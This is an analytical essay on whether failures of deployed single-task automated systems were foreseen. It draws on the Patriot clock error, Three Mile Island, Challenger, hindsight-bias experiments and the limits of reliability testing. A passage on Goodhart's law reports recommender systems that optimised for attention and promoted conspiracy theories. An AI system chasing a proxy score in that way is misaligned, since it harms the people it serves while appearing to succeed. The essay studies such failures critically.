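# Were the failures of deployed single-task automated systems foreseen?

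## The claim that single-task systems fail predictably, and how to test it

Most of the automated systems that companies and governments use do one kind of job. Flight-control software trims an aircraft, a trading program sends orders to an exchange, a pricing model estimates what a house will sell for, and a recommender picks the next video. Some of these systems have failed badly, killing people or losing a great deal of money. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) nonetheless tend to treat such failures as manageable, reasoning that a system with one job has a limited number of ways to go wrong and that a careful maker can list them before release. They contrast these systems with models like those behind ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything and whose failures nobody could list.

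Most of the argument has been about the second half of that contrast. The first half is a claim about the past. Accident reports, regulators' orders, company filings and leaked memos are dated, so anyone can look up who predicted a given failure, in what detail and how long before. Flight-control automation, trading algorithms, pricing models and content recommenders are all documented well enough for this check. "Predictable" needs defining first, because it covers several claims of very different strength.

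### Terms

A single-task system, which much of the literature calls narrow AI, is an automated system built for one kind of job. It can be a trained model or hand-written control software. A general-purpose model is an AI model that people use for many tasks its makers did not list in advance. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) attribute much of the difference to what a new use requires. A narrow tool for a new job needs labelled data and specialist engineers, while a general model needs only a new prompt.

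The line between single-task and general systems is blurry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer a scale with five levels of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. An agent at the lowest level masters a single game but cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related one, while an agent at the highest level can do every cognitive task a human can. Single-task systems sit at or near the bottom. But the scale measures the breadth of a system's task, not the range of conditions it operates in. A program that only routes orders has one task but still faces changing market conditions.

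A failure is an event or lasting pattern in which a deployed system's own operation causes harm or loss that its makers or operators did not intend. This excludes hacking and sabotage but includes harm from software that ran exactly as its programmers wrote it, since the design itself can be bad.

### The assumption in its sources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, call it "relatively easy to envisage the sort of safety issues" that come from AI working only within one domain. They compare this with ordinary engineering, where the designers of a nuclear reactor picture valves failing, computers failing and the core heating up, and build the reactor so that none of these ends in catastrophe. The designer of a toaster pictures bread and a heating element. This method no longer works for an AI that operates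 across many domains, because it will encounter situations that neither its designers nor its users pictured.

Their own examples support the assumption less well than the summary suggests. A toaster is about as single-purpose as a machine can be, yet they note that it may catch fire if someone puts a cloth in it, because the design is then running in a setting the designer never had in mind. They also discuss Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and conclude that even task-specific algorithms of this sort are no longer comparable to a toaster. Its programmers had good reason to expect it to win, but they could not have predicted how it would answer a particular attack on its king.

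More recent work makes this point in terms of testing. Relins and Birks explain that the developer of a narrow system fixes the task in advance, collects examples labeled with the right answer, and trains the model to reduce the difference between its output and that answer. Because inputs and outputs are bounded, they write, "error rates are calculable and failure cases identifiable". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that evaluators can reuse the training data pipeline to measure performance, and can trust the result because the model will only operate within the input space its makers defined.

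An error rate is an average, so a bank may know that its fraud filter wrongly blocks 2% of payments without knowing that it blocks every payment from one small town. Relins and Birks concede that narrow systems could go wrong in ways that were hard to anticipate, but they say that what counted as a right answer was never in doubt. That is a better and more modest claim than saying that the systems failed predictably.

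The other gap is the condition on the inputs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a book that argues for moving beyond narrow systems, lists predictable performance as their first real strength, but states that the inputs must come from the same distribution as the training data. A test measures performance under the conditions that produced the test data. Whether the deployed system keeps operating under those conditions depends on customers, markets, weather and operators, few of which the developer controls.

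Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) includes a timeline of sixteen AI failures, from a 1959 "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real problems to a chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter in 2016. They generalise from these cases that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They admit that this may look trivial but call it a powerful tool for predicting the failures of narrow AI. A later journal version of the paper is titled *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

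The rule is true, and it is true for a reason that has little to do with AI. Suppose a device fails once in a million uses, each use independent of the last. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

which comes to 63% after a million uses and 99% after five million. Any device with a failure rate above zero gets there in the end, including lifts and light bulbs. Since "eventually" sets no date, no observation could count against the rule. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker more or less accept this when they turn to security systems: if yours has not failed, they advise, "just wait longer".

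The rule also doesn't distinguish serious failures from minor ones. The timeline lists a fatal self-driving crash alongside a single game lost by a champion Go program. And the rule misses cases where a system does the task it was built for and causes harm by doing it. In one entry, a factory robot built to grab car parts grabbed a man and killed him.

One of Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's predictions, "Software for generating jokes will occasionally fail to make them funny," only applies their general rule to a particular case. Their prediction that employee-screening software will be systematically biased and so hire low performers is more interesting because it describes how the software will fail. That prediction comes from knowing something about hiring data rather than from the rule, and someone could have used it to design a check.

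### Three grades of prediction

"Its failures are predictable" can therefore mean at least three quite different things. The differences show in a hypothetical case where an automatic insulin pump one day gives a patient a dangerous overdose.

A person foresaw a failure **in kind** if they wrote beforehand that systems of this sort would fail in roughly this way, for example that insulin pumps would sometimes deliver too much. They foresaw it **in mechanism** if they described the causal path the failure later took, for example that a pump with a loose sensor would read blood sugar as high, dose, read high again and keep dosing. They foresaw it **in the instance** if they named both the system and the path, though not necessarily the patient or the day, for example that the clip on this model loosens in hot weather and that its software will then go on dosing.

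The three grades have different uses. Knowing the kind of failure is enough to justify insurance, a spare pump and general vigilance. A designer needs to know the mechanism to decide where to put a check, and a manufacturer needs to know the instance to decide what to recall. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rule falls below all three grades because it doesn't specify how a system will fail.

Being able to predict a system's behavior in general terms does not mean being able to predict it in detail. Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that the developers of the game-playing programs Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero could predict that each would try to win, but not what it would do on a given turn. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose details cannot be predicted without working through every step, but which become predictable at a coarser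 scale. So even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that the kind of trouble is easy to imagine, which is all they assert, it remains open whether anyone will foresee how it actually comes about.

The record of each failure should include four facts besides the grade. The first is who foresaw it, because an engineer who can change the code is in a different position from a critic outside the company. The second is how far ahead they foresaw it, since a correct warning may be useless if it arrives the evening before. The third is whether the forecaster gave odds. "This could fail" is compatible with every outcome, whereas a run of cases can show that "one chance in twenty this year" was badly wrong. The fourth is whether anyone acted. If the makers knew and did nothing, the failure is still consistent with the assumption that such failures can be predicted, but people can no longer take comfort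 in that assumption.

### Foreseen, foreseeable and hindsight

All of this concerns failures that someone *foresaw*, meaning that a record dated before the failure contains the prediction. Inquiries and courts often ask instead whether the failure was *foreseeable*, meaning that a competent person could have predicted it from what was then known. A failure can be foreseeable without being foreseen, as when nobody mentions an obvious flaw for years. Someone can also foresee a failure by a lucky guess, without good evidence for it.

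Archival records can show whether anyone foresaw a failure, but whether it was foreseeable is a judgement made by people who already know what happened. Knowing an outcome tends to make people judge it more predictable, a distortion psychologists call hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

The classic experiment is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, from 1975. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. He divided the readers at random into five groups. The first read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence that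 gave the true outcome, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome in light of the passage.

Readers who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while readers told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates, with readers who believed the Gurkhas had won giving that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among readers who weren't told the outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on two historical events and two psychotherapy cases, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

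Fischhoff considered whether this is only sensible updating, since an outcome is evidence about how likely it was, and his next two experiments bear on that question. In the second experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The average gain barely shrank, to 9.2 points. In the third, he asked people to guess the answers of *other* students who had not known the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. This last task is close to what an accident inquiry does when it asks what the engineers should have seen.

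The bias also affects which facts people consider relevant. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the Gurkha passage on a seven-point scale. The remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students who were given no outcome, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, who described the same effect in intelligence work and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

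Hindsight bias looks real on average, but its size is less settled than its fame suggests, and it doesn't appear reliably in any one sample. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a moderate mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment and found support for the bias. The replication database FORRT, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists that effect as 0.60 with 890 participants. A preregistered replication, also called *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between the groups, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT records another failed replication from 2024, but both add a test of depressive symptoms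 and report their results in nearly the same words, so they may well be the same study.

Trying to avoid hindsight bias does not seem to remove it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, concludes that warning people has no discernible effect. The paper suggests that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce the bias.

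Two working rules follow. The first is that only dated documents can show that someone foresaw a failure, because even honest people can misremember what they expected. In early 1972 Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and some time after the trips asked them to recall their estimates. Fischhoff reports that when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it higher odds than they had. An engineer who says after a crash that everybody was worried may be making the same mistake.

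The second rule is for "foreseeable", which a document cannot settle. The word is worth using only where one can point to a specific step (a calculation, a test, an inspection of a particular piece of code) that people could have taken with the facts they had at the time, and that would have exposed the fault. A general sense that they ought to have known is not enough, because the students in Jerusalem and Beer Sheba had the same sense about the Gurkhas once they had been told an outcome.

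### Warnings about systems that did not fail

Relying on dated documents still leaves a selection problem. After a disaster, investigators search the files of the system that failed but rarely those of systems that kept working.

Suppose there are 100 systems and 10 of them fail. Investigators find that 8 of the 10 had attracted warnings beforehand, and report, correctly, that 80% of the failures came with a warning. That sounds like a strong case for predictability. But suppose that 60 of the 90 sound systems had attracted warnings too:

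| | Failed | Did not fail | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 8 | 60 | 68 | 12% |
| Without a warning | 2 | 30 | 32 | 6% |
| All systems | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

Before hearing of any warning, a manager should put the chance of failure at 10%. A warning raises it only to about 12%, because 8 of the 68 systems that attracted warnings failed. If only 9 of the sound systems had attracted warnings, the chance would have been 8 in 17, or 47%, and the manager should have stopped work and investigated. A study of the ten failures alone would find in both cases that 80% had attracted warnings.

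Yudkowsky applied the point to the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the site GreaterWrong. He argued that minor warnings of the plot were bound to turn up afterwards, but that the agencies had presumably also received minor warnings of many other things.

Selection can also mislead in the opposite direction. Some of the 60 warnings about sound systems may have been right, and the systems may be sound because someone acted on them. If 20 of those warnings led engineers to find and repair a real fault, then 28 of the 68 warnings were correct, or 41%, and people were predicting faults well. Those 20 cases involve no failure and usually no public inquiry. A collection of famous failures is therefore a poor place to look for warnings that worked or for false alarms (warnings of failures that did not occur).

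The grades help a little with this. A warning in kind takes almost no effort, and people write one about nearly every new system, so it hardly helps distinguish systems that will fail from those that won't. At the extreme, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rule applies to all 100 systems, so it leaves the chance of failure at 10%. A warning that sets out a mechanism takes work, and one that names both the system and the mechanism also takes access to the system. There are probably fewer of these warnings about sound systems, though that is a guess until someone counts them.

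### A worked case: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had one job, to track an incoming aircraft or missile and shoot it down. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

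Once the Patriot's radar has picked up a target, its computer works out a small region of sky, the range gate, where the target ought to appear next. It ignores everything outside that region. The calculation needs the target's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary the number 0.1 runs on for ever, as one third does in decimal, and the machine had room for only 24 bits of it. *Some disasters caused by numerical errors*, a George Mason University web page, puts the resulting loss at about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks:

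0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO's table shows the range gate shifting by 55 metres after 8 hours of running, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100. After about 20 hours, the target falls outside the gate and the system can no longer track it.

The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the truncated clock caused the failure only in combination with an incomplete software update. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses. If both times are short by the same 0.0001%, so is the interval, and an error that small is harmless. But the software was twenty years old, and its programmers had to adapt it in a hurry to fast ballistic missiles. They added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but inserted it in only some of the roughly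 half a dozen places that needed it. The program was then subtracting a rough time from an accurate one, so the previously harmless error no longer cancelled.

The Army had been warned of the problem. Israeli crews also operated Patriots and recorded their performance, which the Americans did not do for fear that data recorders might shut the system down. GAO found that on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing the range gate 20% off centre after 8 hours of continuous running. This was a precursor, an earlier and smaller event with the same cause as the later failure. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that very long run times could shift the range gate and leave the target off centre, and that new software was on its way, but it did not specify how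 long "very long" was. On 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Wartime transport delayed the corrected software, which arrived the next day.

This particular failure was foreseen. The people responsible for the code had the data 14 days ahead, and 4 days ahead they sent users a dated message that named the system and described how it could fail. They didn't say how likely a failure was. They acted quite fast, taking five days to write a correction and ten to deliver it, but they misjudged how long people would run the system. Officials told GAO that they had thought the Israeli experience was atypical and had assumed no one would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for a few hours at a time in one place, but in the Gulf it stayed in place and guarded airfields around the clock.

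One step in the path went unforeseen but should count as foreseeable, because the Army had the data to predict it. Project officials knew that the system loses a Scud once the gate shifts by 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so if 8 hours give 20%, 20 hours give 50%. GAO notes that the Army never used the Israeli data to work this out. Anyone in Huntsville could have done so on 11 February and sent out a message giving the 20-hour limit. Switching the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

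It is harder to say whether the failure was foreseeable earlier than that. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, identifies two faults that competent software engineering should have avoided: the program stored time in a form unfit for the calculation, and it measured time from start-up when the tracking task needed only a relative time. Avoiding either fault would have prevented the error. He also notes that the GAO report leaves it unclear whether the Patriot's requirements ever limited its running time. His argument about good practice is persuasive, but he was writing 24 years after the failure, when the cause was known. On Skeel's account, the original program's handling of time was harmless, so a reviewer in the 1970s might have disliked the design and still predicted no failure. The failure was easier to foresee when the program was modified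 during the war, because a search for every place that converted clock time would have found the ones the programmers had missed.

The Patriot office changed the system's software six times during the conflict. GAO does not report how many other anomalies the office heard about in those weeks or how many proved unimportant, so it is unclear how much the Israeli data stood out when they arrived. It is also uncertain whether fixing the clock error would have saved the barracks. In a later review, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the Patriot's engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16%. Even with the correction installed, the battery's chance of destroying the Scud may have been low.

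## What accident theory and testing theory say can be foreseen

The clock error at Dhahran was harmless until programmers corrected it in some places but not others, creating a dangerous combination of corrected and uncorrected code that nobody had planned. The Army had seen the error's effect in Israeli data two weeks before the Scud struck. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such unplanned combinations make some accidents impossible to foresee. Barry Turner, also a sociologist, argued that disasters nearly always give warnings, which organisations misread or ignore. Software engineers have asked, more narrowly, how much makers can learn about a system's future failures by running it.

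### Normal accidents

Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, began with the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Trouble in a water-purifying unit stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The backup supply did not help, because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. A relief valve then opened and stuck, letting cooling water drain away. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps came on, but the operators saw pressure rising in the pressuriser, a vessel next to the reactor, and feared that it would fill completely. They cut the pumps back, as they had been trained to do, and over half the core melted.

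Perrow called this a "normal accident" in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and extended the idea to other industries in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). By "normal" he means that the accident follows from how the system is built, however careful the staff are, not that such accidents are frequent. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

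Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, for instance because two subsystems share a power supply or because gauges measure a quantity only indirectly. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells a case in which trouble involving a coffee maker left an airliner without landing flaps, reverse thrust or anti-skid brakes, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. **Tight coupling** means that the process has little slack. Its steps follow a fixed order, nobody can delay or replace them, and a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take an absent teacher's class. Perrow classed nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft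 as having both properties.

Simple counting shows why designers cannot check every interaction. A system with *n* parts has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of parts, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 parts. It also has 161,700 possible groups of three and nearly four million groups of four, the number of failures at Three Mile Island. On an assembly line of 100 stations where each affects only the next, there are 99 pairs to check. The larger counts exaggerate the problem, because most parts of a real machine never influence one another and engineers work hard to keep it that way. But designers who checked every pair could still miss an accident that needed four failures.

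If Perrow is right, the inquiry into such an accident should find several small, familiar faults and no earlier document that connects them. Having a single task does not protect a system from such accidents, because a program that only sends orders to an exchange may still interact with thousands of other programs within milliseconds. Perrow's 2001 entry lists global financial markets and software as possible additions to the risky group.

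Perrow says that normal accidents are rare and that preventable failures of single components are vastly more common. He excludes the Challenger shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl, in 1986, was the kind of event he had foreseen, but by his own account it was not a normal accident, so his theory does not cover how it happened.

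The engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors think Perrow's theory sorts systems badly (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). They point out that commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate, though the theory implies they should be among the most dangerous systems, and that mining has always been dangerous, though Perrow rates it as fairly simple and loosely coupled. They attribute this to his classifying whole industries, even though designs within an industry differ. They also quote a footnote in which he concedes that he may have inferred complexity and coupling partly from how often systems had accidents. Anyone testing the theory therefore has to judge a system's complexity from its design, before looking at how it failed.

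### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley studied organisations that had few accidents where many would be expected. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described three in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987): a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They and later writers credited this record to habits such as constant attention to small failures, reluctance to accept simple explanations, and letting whoever knows most decide in a crisis. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

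The Navy's record did improve. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But those totals cover the whole Navy and aren't adjusted for how much it flew, and better aircraft as well as better habits would have lowered them.

Leveson and her colleagues raise the harder objection that the Berkeley group chose organisations because they were safe, so it could not tell whether their habits made them safe. Unlike most organisations, these also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier could postpone flying. A pilot can nearly always call off a landing safely at sea, but at a busy airport may encounter another aircraft taking off. If the objection is right, well-run organisations should foresee failures best where the technology is old and stable, and surprises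 should be most common after its design or use changes. The Patriot failure fits this pattern, since the Army had modified the software in a hurry and begun to run the system round the clock.

### Warnings that people explain away

Turner, a British sociologist, studied the reports of public inquiries and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) summarises the stages by which he thought disasters develop. People start with accepted beliefs about a hazard and take precautions based on them. During an "incubation period", which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs pile up, but nobody notices or understands them. Eventually some trigger shows that the beliefs were wrong. Turner's reasons why people miss the signs include rigid beliefs, "decoy" problems that draw attention from a bigger one, disregard for complaints from outsiders,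 information lost in noise, out-of-date rules and reluctance to fear the worst.

Perrow's article gives a good example. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency pumps, but the plant was running at about 9% of capacity and they found the valve in time. A company engineer who investigated proposed warning every plant with this equipment. His memo circulated for months. When a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at a water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem", and the colleague was unsure which problem he meant. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, had also worked out on paper how rising pressure in the pressuriser could mislead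 operators into starving the core of water. The US nuclear regulator had his report by November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox had it by April 1978.

Several of Turner's reasons apply. Michelson was an outsider, a full pressuriser was the decoy, and the regulator was receiving some 2,000 incident reports a year. Yet Perrow maintains that the accident was "unforeseeable" and that these papers look like warnings only in hindsight. He has one strong point, which is that a warning can describe a mechanism correctly and still be a poor guide to action. Babcock & Wilcox's specialists had a real reason to hesitate, and when the company sent out the new instructions after the accident, they proved dangerous at another plant and it largely reversed them.

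That defends the people who hesitated, but it does not make the accident unforeseeable. Michelson had already described the misleading pressure and the operators' response, and the stuck valve and that same response had already occurred together at Davis-Besse. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, likewise concludes that management failures readily explain what happened. Three Mile Island, the standard example of normal accident theory, therefore fits Turner's account at least as well.

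In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers came to accept a warning sign as normal. The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber O-rings sealing their joints. When rings came back scorched, engineers analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each safe flight then made the next case of damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**, and she stressed that the people involved were mostly following the rules. On the eve of Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. Managers overruled them, a joint failed and seven astronauts died. Leveson and her colleagues note that managers had also relied on a second ring as a backup, but that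 the same conditions caused both rings to fail.

If Turner and Vaughan are right, the files on a failed system should show that someone knew how it could fail, that smaller events of the same type had already happened, and that someone wrote down a reason for carrying on. The files on a sound system may show the same, since engineers who accept a harmless anomaly go through the same steps as the shuttle engineers did.

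### What failure-free testing can establish

A maker who doubts both memos and sociology can simply run the system and count failures. Suppose that it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, each hour independent of the others. The chance of no failure in *n* hours is

e^(−λn)

Setting this probability equal to 5% gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, or λ ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of *n* hours without failure would be less than 5%. So after *n* hours without failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

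Testing works well for modest reliability targets. To show that a model fails on fewer than one case in a thousand, its maker needs about 3,000 representative cases without a failure. Aviation's target is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing takes 3 billion hours without failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing cannot feasibly establish reliability this high.

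Like a trained model's error rate, the bound holds only if the test resembles real use, however many hours the test runs. Suppose an Army tester ran a Patriot for a thousand eight-hour sessions, restarting it each time. After 8,000 hours without losing a target, the tester would put the failure rate below one per 2,667 hours. But a battery left running would still lose its targets after about 20 hours.

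Other evidence can help, but less than one might hope. Makers can build several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail once in 10,000 hours would rarely fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether failures are independent, using 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people find the same inputs difficult. Butler and Finelli add that when failures are very rare, measuring how often versions fail together would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

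Mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but it only establishes that a program meets its specification. The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its software did what its specification required. Unfolding the legs during descent produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Leveson and her colleagues stress that no component failed. Proving the software correct would not have saved the lander, because finding the fault required someone to consider the legs and the software together.

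Experience with similar systems can count as prior evidence. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much it would have to supply. In a simple version of their argument, a person's beliefs before testing give the system a chance of

b / (b + t)

of running for *t* hours without failure. The person thus gives it even odds of lasting *b* hours. After *n* clean hours, Bayes' rule replaces *b* with *b* + *n*. Someone who starts with no confidence at all (b = 0) may therefore expect, at even odds, only as many good hours as they have already seen. To expect a million hours after testing for a thousand, they must have expected 999,000 beforehand. Nearly all of the confidence then comes from the earlier belief, and the testing adds almost nothing.

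Failures that escape competent testing should therefore be either too rare for the test to catch or caused by conditions that the test left out. In either case, a long clean record before a disaster is not surprising, and it is weak evidence about whether people could have foreseen the failure by analysing the design.

### Operators who take over and targets that stop working

Two predictions about automation in particular predate nearly all the systems in question. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and people are bad at watching a display on which nothing happens. An operator who has not been controlling the process also has a poor sense of its current state.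 The automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. So the better the system usually works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare failure. Arnold and Toner add in *AI Accidents* (2021) that some systems now act too fast for anyone to intervene.

Bainbridge foresaw a kind of failure and much of its mechanism, but could not predict which machine would fail this way. If she was right, accident reports should describe operators who were slow to understand what the automation was doing, and manufacturers who had expected them to understand quickly. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS, an automatic trimming function on its 737 MAX, are a direct test of this prediction.

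The other prediction comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. In its general form, **Goodhart's law** holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people or machines optimise for it. The law is relevant to any system with a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what its makers want.

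Some of the effect is plain statistics. Let an item's score be *p* = *v* + *e*, where *v* is its real value and *e* is everything else that raises the score. Suppose that *v* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal spread. The average value of items that score *p* is then

p / 2

An item that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and an item that scores 8 is worth 4. The harder a system searches for high scores, the more the scores overstate the value of what it finds. In this model the value still rises, so the result is disappointing but not harmful. Harm requires an additional cause. Whatever makes up *e* may itself be bad for people, as when a video holds their attention by frightening them, or people may learn what the system rewards and produce more of it.

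A failure of this sort should first look like success on the maker's measure, and people who measure something else should be the ones who notice the harm. We cannot tell from the law what form the harm will take. Arnold and Toner use this reasoning to explain why recommenders built to hold attention promoted conspiracy theories, but they wrote in 2021, when the problem was already well known.

### Normal accident theory in writing on AI

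Most writers who apply Perrow to AI argue from the properties of the technology. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy, 2023) argues that AI systems are already complex, that connecting them will couple them tightly, and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. Like Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rule, this prediction has no date. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) similarly predicts that AI components will make systems less comprehensible and normal accidents more common. Williams and Yampolskiy report that 8 of 92 incidents in a public database involved some malice, but they do not report how many arose from unexpected interactions, which is the figure needed to support their argument. They also quote Shrivastava and colleagues, who accept that accidents are inevitable in the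 long run but reply that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait exceeds the system's life.

Williams and Yampolskiy's best example is much older than today's AI. In the 1970s and 1980s engineers built controllers that adjusted themselves by estimating how the machine they controlled behaved. Some ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled again. During smooth running the controller received too little information, so its estimates drifted until they were badly wrong. The oscillation supplied new information, which corrected them. Williams and Yampolskiy say that designers could not have predicted this "bursting", because it appeared only when the controller was running a real machine. That may be true of the first case, but once engineers had explained bursting, anyone who built a similar controller could look for it.

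In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) calls surprises that people can learn from in this way "epistemic accidents", in which engineers act on a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. In 1988 a Boeing 737 over Hawaii lost an eighteen-foot strip of its cabin roof, although its designers had good reason to think that any tear would stop at the edge of a small panel. Unlike Perrow's coincidences, which should hardly ever repeat, such accidents are likely to recur, Downer argues, because other systems rest on the same belief.

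The security researcher Johann Rehberger (2025) also draws on Vaughan in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, arguing that companies have come to trust the unreliable output of language models because nothing terrible has happened yet.

### Telling the theories apart

Downer writes that Turner, Vaughan and most of their colleagues treat accidents as failures of foresight, which someone could in principle have prevented by heeding the signs, while Perrow holds that a normal accident gives no usable signs. Perrow would therefore expect a system's failure mechanism to have surprised everyone, whereas Turner and Vaughan would expect to find that somebody knew about it and that others discounted the warning.

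Investigators can nearly always show that somebody knew about each separate fault, and Perrow would expect that. For this test, a document counts against him only if it dates from before the failure and explains how the fault would lead to the harm, including why the safeguard would fail. A note that relief valves sometimes stick would not qualify, but Michelson's report does, because it explained why operators would turn off the pumps meant to protect the core.

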